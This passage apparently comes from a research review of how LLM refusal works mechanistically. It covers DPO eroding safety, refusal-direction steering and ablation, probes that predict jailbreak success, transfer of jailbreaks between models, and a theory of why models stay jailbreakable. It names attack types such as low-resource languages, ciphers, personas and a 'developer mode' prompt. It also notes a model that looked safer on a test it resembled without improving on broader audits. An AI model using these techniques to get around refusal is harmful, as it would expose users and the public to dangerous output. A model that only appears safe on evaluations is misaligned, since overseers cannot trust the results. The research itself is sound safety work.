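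The training data help explain why. The researchers used sparse autoencoder features to compare the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset. In some groups of examples, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. Across the dataset, features that were more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones tended to become more common in Llama-3.1-8B's responses after training (R² = 0.9).

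Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the loss of safety. *Filtering* removed the pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. *Reward shaping* kept every pair but added a term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here βΔ measures how much training has shifted the model toward the preferred response, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The scores s⁺ and s⁻ measure how far the preferred and rejected responses extend along the refusal direction, and λ is negative. Suppose λ is −2, the preferred response complies and scores −1, and the rejected one refuses and scores 1. The added term is 4, so at the start of training the loss is already near 0 and the pair has almost no influence. If the preferred response is instead the refusal, the term is −4 and the pair has nearly twice its usual influence.

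The table gives the average rate of harmful answers at each stage, using the best setting for each method:

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | With filtering | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu-3-70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Reward shaping worked best on harmful requests but also made the models refuse more harmless ones. Llama answered 98.8% of one set of harmless requests after ordinary DPO and 84.4% with reward shaping.

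To find out how DPO affected the refusal direction, Bhalla and colleagues computed the direction from harmful and harmless prompts before DPO, then used it to steer each trained model. Less effective steering could mean that the direction had rotated or that refusal had become harder to control with any single direction. To distinguish between these explanations, they repeated the test with a new direction computed from the trained model. If the old direction had simply rotated, the new one should work as well as the old one did before DPO.

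Ordinary DPO, filtering and reward shaping preserved the original direction's effect. As far as steering tests can show, these methods seem to change how often a model refuses without replacing the mechanism. HARC would be useful to add to this comparison because it trains the harm and refusal readings to rise together, which changes the directions' activity more directly.

The exception was a method that pushed the model's activations away from refusal while the model learned some of the preferred responses, so that it would have to develop a stronger tendency to refuse. After training, the refusal directions from before and after training were both less effective at making the model comply. The new direction worked somewhat better than the old one, so the direction may have rotated somewhat, but rotation can't explain the whole change.

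Bhalla and colleagues treat this as damage to the refusal direction, but it could also be resistance. The model was trained to produce the preferred responses under much the same steering that the researchers later used to make it comply. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced harmful answers to 5.9%, so the model could still refuse well. In Tulu-3-70B, it reduced them only to 17.9%, while steering on the rejected responses instead reduced them to 8.8% and preserved the direction's effect.

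This study and Labunets's checkpoints both suggest that fine-tuning on example responses largely sets the refusal direction, and that later training mostly adjusts how readily a model refuses. Other parts of the mechanism may still change, since harmful generation in OLMo-3-7B became easier to separate from other abilities after preference training. Neither study tested whether a preserved direction still responds to unfamiliar languages or encodings.

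### Does reducing sycophancy strengthen refusal?

Another approach is to train a broader trait that might affect how a model responds to many kinds of request. A *sycophantic* model tells users what they want to hear, and the same eagerness to please might explain some of its compliance with harmful requests. If so, making a model less sycophantic could strengthen its refusal of harmful requests that its safety training never covered. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B) in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*.

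For each model, the researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. They added this feature to the model's activations while fine-tuning it on sycophantic answers, then stopped adding it before testing. The idea is that the weights don't have to change as much to produce sycophancy if the added feature already supplies it. In 35B-A3B, the sycophancy rate was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers. Subtracting a modest amount of the feature during training had the opposite effect.

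Refusals of 296 plainly worded harmful requests did not follow the same pattern. In 2B, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points, but refusals also fell, by 7.1 points. In 35B-A3B, refusals rose by only 1.7 points, or about five requests, and adding random features could raise them as much. Increasing sycophancy didn't consistently weaken refusals either. These results are fairly strong evidence against a simple link between sycophancy and refusal, because one-seventh of the answer pairs used to find the feature involved harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer complied.

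The results were more promising when the researchers added a sentence using praise, trust or disappointment to press the model to comply:

| Model | Change in refusals under pressure after ordinary sycophancy training | Difference when training included the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −7.8 points | +17.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −25.3 points | +14.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27.7 points | +26.4 points |

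The last column is relative to ordinary sycophancy training, so in the two larger models the method mostly prevented damage that training would otherwise have caused. Only the 2B model refused more than its base model, and it was trained with a revised recipe that Wang, Zou and Wu call exploratory. The added sentences also told the models to comply, so the benefit may not come entirely from resisting social pressure. Wang, Zou and Wu didn't measure whether the models recognized the harm, which would help show whether the models had been complying to please the user.

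### The same examples can generalize differently

What a model learns before alignment training can change how it generalizes from that training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a *model spec*, a description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them on examples of aligned behavior. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the spec in the earlier documents.

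Training on examples that closely resemble a test can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehavior by AI agents. The model did better on that test but no better on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behavior more broadly. The model trained on similar dilemmas may have learned to respond to features specific to those dilemmas, much as a probe can learn to recognize a dataset instead of harm. Comparing the models' activations on the test and the audits would help check this.

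Anthropic's interpretability team is also working on generalization. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists the basic science of generalization among the team's research directions and writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape its models' alignment. Lindsey is writing about alignment in general, not refusals in particular.

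## Have mechanistic accounts predicted safety failures before they were discovered?

An account of refusal would be most useful to developers if it told them where a model will fail before users find out. But an account fitted to a known failure can sound just as convincing as one that predicted it. It helps to sort claims of success into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. Explanation: researchers know about a failure and find something inside the model that accounts for it.
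2. Correlation: an internal measurement rises and falls with failure rates across cases that researchers have already observed.
3. Held-out prediction: researchers build the account on some cases, then use it to predict cases that played no part in building it.
4. Discovery: the account points to a kind of failure that nobody had observed, and a test confirms it.

Li, Yong and Bach found that sentence retrieval correlates with how well toxicity training transfers between languages. Held-out predictions vary widely in difficulty, because results on new prompts from a familiar attack are much easier to predict than results on a new attack, language or model.

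### Which came first, the failure or the explanation?

Three well-known failures provide a rough historical test. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) cites Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, first posted in October 2023. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, credit a character-substitution attack to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) and attacks that fill the prompt with examples to Anil and colleagues (2024). Mechanistic studies followed:

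| Failure | Behavioral report | Mechanistic studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | October 2023 (Yong, Menghini and Bach) | 2025 (Wang and colleagues), June 2026 (Aziz and colleagues) |
| Encoded or disguised text | 2023 (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt) | 2025 (Lindsey and colleagues), 2026 (Frank) |
| Long runs of examples | 2024 (Anil and colleagues) | 2026 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) |

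The gaps are approximate because earlier work may exist in either column. In all three cases, though, the failure was already public before the mechanistic study listed here explained it.

This is weaker evidence about what mechanistic accounts can predict than it might seem. All three failures were already public when Arditi and colleagues published the single-direction result in 2024, so nobody could have used it to predict them. Researchers also tend to study a failure because it is already known. A fairer test would be how well published accounts predicted the results when someone checked them on new cases.

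Mechanistic accounts also have to predict failures better than a simpler explanation does. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt attributed some failures to *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's general abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. This explanation suggests that researchers could find failures without looking inside a model, by trying any format that the model can read but that is probably rare in safety training.

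### Published accounts tested on new cases

Wang and colleagues proposed that a model's refusal direction is shared across languages. Ivanova tested this in Qwen2.5-14B with three languages that Wang and colleagues had not tested. The English direction transferred to all three, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions mostly failed to control refusal. The account's prediction for new languages therefore partly failed, although Wang and colleagues had limited their main claim to languages in which the model reliably refuses.

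Belarusian didn't meet that condition, yet its direction transferred well. Partly because of this result, Ivanova added a middle category for "partially-aligned" languages. The revised account fits the four languages better, but it needs to be tested on languages that weren't used to develop it.

Other accounts have had mixed results on new models. Only some of what *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found in Sarvam-30B recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Images do not always weaken refusal, either. Zou, Kang and colleagues found that images made harmful requests look safer to two models, but blank images later made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini refuse more.

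### Predicting whether an unfamiliar jailbreak will work

Kirch and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of held-out prediction. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and reported 10,800 attempts in total. (35 times 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the requests without an attack.) They ran the attempts on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used an automated grader to decide which ones produced harmful answers.

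The team then trained probes to predict success from the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. Every request was harmful, so detecting harm was not enough to predict which attempts would work. The main probes used the activation averaged over all layers. One was linear, and the other two, a small transformer and a small neural network with eight hidden units (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), could learn nonlinear patterns.

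When the training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate in the two Llama models and Ministral and at least 70% accurate in Gemma and Qwen. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, because the data contained equal numbers of successes and failures. This is an easier kind of held-out prediction, because the prompts were new but the attack methods were familiar.

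For the harder test, they took the most successful attacks and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the missing attacks was much lower:

| Probe | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47% | 62% | 64% | 79% | 41% |
| Transformer | 61% | 56% | 62% | 76% | 48% |
| MLP | 52% | 55% | 55% | 74% | 51% |

On unfamiliar attacks, the linear probe scored an average of 59% across the five models, the transformer 61% and the MLP 57%, so the nonlinear probes had no clear advantage.

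The results may be even weaker than they look. Each of these tests seems to have used about 300 attempts, roughly one per request, without balancing successes and failures. The best attack on Llama-3.2-3B worked only 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate for that model, compared with 64% for the best probe. Some of the shortfall could come from the cutoff, because a probe trained on balanced data may rank attempts well but label too many as successes when most attempts fail. Reporting AUC would show whether that happened.

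Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, though they acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form their probes can't detect. The probes may also have failed to transfer because of a poorly placed cutoff. Either way, someone using these probes on most of the models would have had little warning of a new attack.

The probes identified features that affect behavior. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, shifting activations to increase the MLP probe's score for success raised the average compliance rate from 21.0% to 41.0%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had smaller effects, raising compliance to 27.8% and lowering it to 15.2%. Kirch and colleagues see this as evidence that the relevant features are nonlinear. But the MLP method adjusted each activation in several steps until the probe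 gave a target score, whereas the linear method added the same vector everywhere. The MLP method's extra flexibility might explain some of the difference.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more overlap between attacks. They extracted a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make dissimilar classes less effective, which suggested to them that the classes may exploit a common mechanism. Both findings can be right. If several jailbreaks weaken refusal in different ways, a probe trained on one may miss the others, but steering the model toward refusal can still counteract them all. Steering can therefore work against a new attack without helping anyone predict that the attack will succeed.

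### Using one model's failures to predict another's

Failures can also transfer between models, which gives developers another way to anticipate them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested how well 33 attacks transferred between every pair of 20 open-weight models. An attack that worked on one model was more likely to work on another if it was strong on the first and if the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. Attacks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that used ciphers. The study suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

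These are correlations, and similar models may share other things, such as training data. The researchers therefore tried to raise similarity directly through *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's responses. They used the teacher's responses only for harmless instructions. For harmful instructions, they trained the student on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safeguards.

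The largest increase in similarity, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from training Qwen2.5-14B on a Gemma 2 model's responses. Two other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. At each stage of training, the researchers selected the attacks that scored above some threshold on the student and averaged their success on the teacher:

transfer = average success on the teacher of attacks with strength ≥ τ on the student

This average rose in all three pairs at every threshold tested. The teacher didn't change, so the increase can't have come from a weaker teacher. An attack's success against the student had become a better predictor of its success against the teacher.

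Greater similarity could explain the increase in transfer, but so could the extra refusal training. If the student learned to resist weak attacks, only the strongest attacks would still pass the threshold, and strong attacks transfer better anyway. Similarity also leveled off early in training, while transfer kept rising. Training the student on the same refusals without the teacher's responses would help separate these effects. One version of the abstract describes the increase in transfer as causal, while the conference abstract uses the weaker word "systematically".

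Shared internal representations can't fully explain why attacks transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves in a simple setting that two networks can compute the same outputs through different representations, so an input that fools one would also fool the other. By contrast, in the paper's experiments on language models, attacks that altered internal representations worked on the original model but failed to transfer. Such attacks did transfer between vision-language models whose internal geometry matched closely enough.

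Some evidence also supports held-out prediction for new models. In *One Leak Away* (2025), probes on a pretrained model's activations predicted which attacks would carry over to a fine-tuned version left out of the probes' training, with about 75% accuracy or higher from the middle layers onward. Developers could use such predictions to choose which known attacks to test first on a new model. However, the attacks had to exist already, so neither study reaches the grade of discovery.

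### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) look for the smallest set of internal changes that would make one particular jailbreak fail. If jailbreaks work in different ways, a single explanation for all of them may be the wrong goal.

Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It matches the tokens of the two prompts, then considers changing the jailbreak's activation at one token along one sparse autoencoder direction v, so that it matches the original there. The estimated effect of each change is:

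effect ≈ (gradient · v) × ((h_original − h_jailbreak) · v)

The gradient describes how the difference between the model's two predictions for the first response token changes as the activation moves. LOCA multiplies the gradient along v by the distance the activation would move in that direction. If the gradient is −0.2 and the original is 3 units higher along v, the change should reduce the difference by about 0.6. LOCA makes the change expected to reduce the difference most, recalculates everything and repeats.

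In Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored the opening of a refusal after an average of about six changes in early layers. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes, apparently because they averaged effects over all tokens and chose every change at once. In Gemma-3-27B, LOCA needed about nine changes and worked reliably only from around layer 36.

Kumar and Ahuja counted a response as a success when its first token matched that of the original refusal. This is a generous test, because their method chose the changes to make those predictions agree. They also used an automated grader to check some complete responses from Llama, and they acknowledge that the first token can be misleading.

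In one example, a jailbreak told Llama that it was in a privileged developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. This suggests that the jailbreak both hid the harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. The explanation at layer 3 was less clear because LOCA needed five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

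This work challenges the idea that every jailbreak succeeds by suppressing the same signal, but it doesn't rule out a shared refusal direction. Different changes in early layers could all affect that direction in later layers. In the middle layers, LOCA's changes were increasingly at the template tokens after the request, where other studies find the refusal direction. Measuring that direction before and after each set of changes would show how much of their effect passes through it.

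LOCA can only explain known failures because it needs a jailbreak that has already succeeded and a version that the model refused. Researchers could test whether the features that LOCA changes for some jailbreaks predict which new jailbreaks will succeed.

### A theory of why jailbreaks persist

A different approach is to ask whether any model with this architecture must have weaknesses. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, treat a prompt as a point that can move continuously, although real prompts consist of separate tokens. Let g be the direction in which a small change to a harmful input most increases the model's tendency to answer. Let U contain the directions that change the harmful meaning the model finds in the input. A *refusal-escape direction* is what remains of g after removing the part in U:

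R = g − (the part of g that lies in U)

Suppose g = (3, 4) and the harmful meaning depends only on the first entry. Then R = (0, 4), so increasing the second entry pushes the model toward answering without changing how harmful the request is. If R is zero, then to a first approximation no sufficiently small change can do this.

Chen, Liu and Cao prove that R is exactly the sum of contributions from different parts of the model, including attention, feed-forward layers and normalization (a rescaling step). One contribution, the *terminal source*, is the part of the choice between answering and refusing at the end of the network that the model's interpretation of harm doesn't explain. The decomposition follows from the chain rule of calculus and holds for any U the researchers choose. It shows where a weakness would come from, but not whether U captures the model's understanding of harm.

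Their main theorem concerns getting rid of these directions completely. It assumes that:

- small changes affect the model's interpretation of harm only along the directions in U
- the relevant functions are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, throughout a connected region that contains both harmful and harmless inputs
- what the attention and feed-forward layers must do to make R zero on harmful inputs is a different function from what they must do to respond well to harmless ones

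Under these assumptions, no setting of the model's weights can meet both requirements exactly, because a real-analytic function's values on even a small open region determine its values throughout the connected region containing it. The layers would have to follow one function everywhere to remove the escape directions, but a different one on harmless inputs to stay useful.

The word "exactly" is important here. A polynomial that equals 0 throughout one interval equals 0 everywhere, so it can't equal 1 on another interval. But it can stay within 0.001 of 0 on one interval and within 0.001 of 1 on another. Similarly, the theorem doesn't rule out a useful model whose escape directions are too small to matter. Chen, Liu and Cao acknowledge this, and say they haven't proved that the last assumption holds for every real model. The theorem also doesn't show that an attacker could follow an escape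 direction using actual words.

Their experiments covered five attacks on five Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They had no independent measure of U, so they defined it as the direction that most affects refusal for the original harmful request. This definition makes R zero at the start. R became much larger after they added blank tokens. That increase was almost inevitable, because U contained no directions at the new positions, so any effect of those positions on refusal counted toward R.

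They also found that R accounted for nearly all of the shift toward answering as a request gradually became a jailbreak. This may also partly reflect the setup, because U was a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions for every token, and most attacks add text at positions that U doesn't cover. Chen, Liu and Cao suggest more informative tests, such as comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones and checking whether attacks succeed less often when R is suppressed. For now, the theory offers a possible explanation of known failures and implies that some weakness will probably remain, but it doesn't identify which untested inputs will expose it.

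### How close has anyone come to discovery?

None of these studies reports a forecast registered before data collection, though such forecasts may exist elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues' ablation experiments are one of two earlier results that come closest to discovering a new failure. They revealed an unusually simple way to disable refusal, but the method edits the model's activations rather than giving it an unfamiliar input.

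Anthropic's researchers came closer to predicting a safety failure when they changed the input in a follow-up to their study of a hidden word. They separated the word's letters, expecting Claude 3.5 Haiku to refuse less, but it seemed to refuse more. They found this behavior by reading the model's answers.

Advance prediction is also difficult in practice because researchers have to run the model on a prompt to read its activations, and letting it answer usually takes little more computation. A mechanistic prediction therefore saves effort mainly when it identifies which kinds of input to try, or when failures are so rare that ordinary testing would miss them.

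A good first test would use 20 languages in which nobody has tested a particular model's refusals. Researchers could measure the model's internal harm signal on a few dozen translated requests in each language. Before generating any answers, they would publish two predicted refusal rates for each language, one based on the harm signal and one based only on how much text in that language the model probably saw in training. If the harm signal gave better predictions, it would provide information that mismatched generalization alone doesn't.
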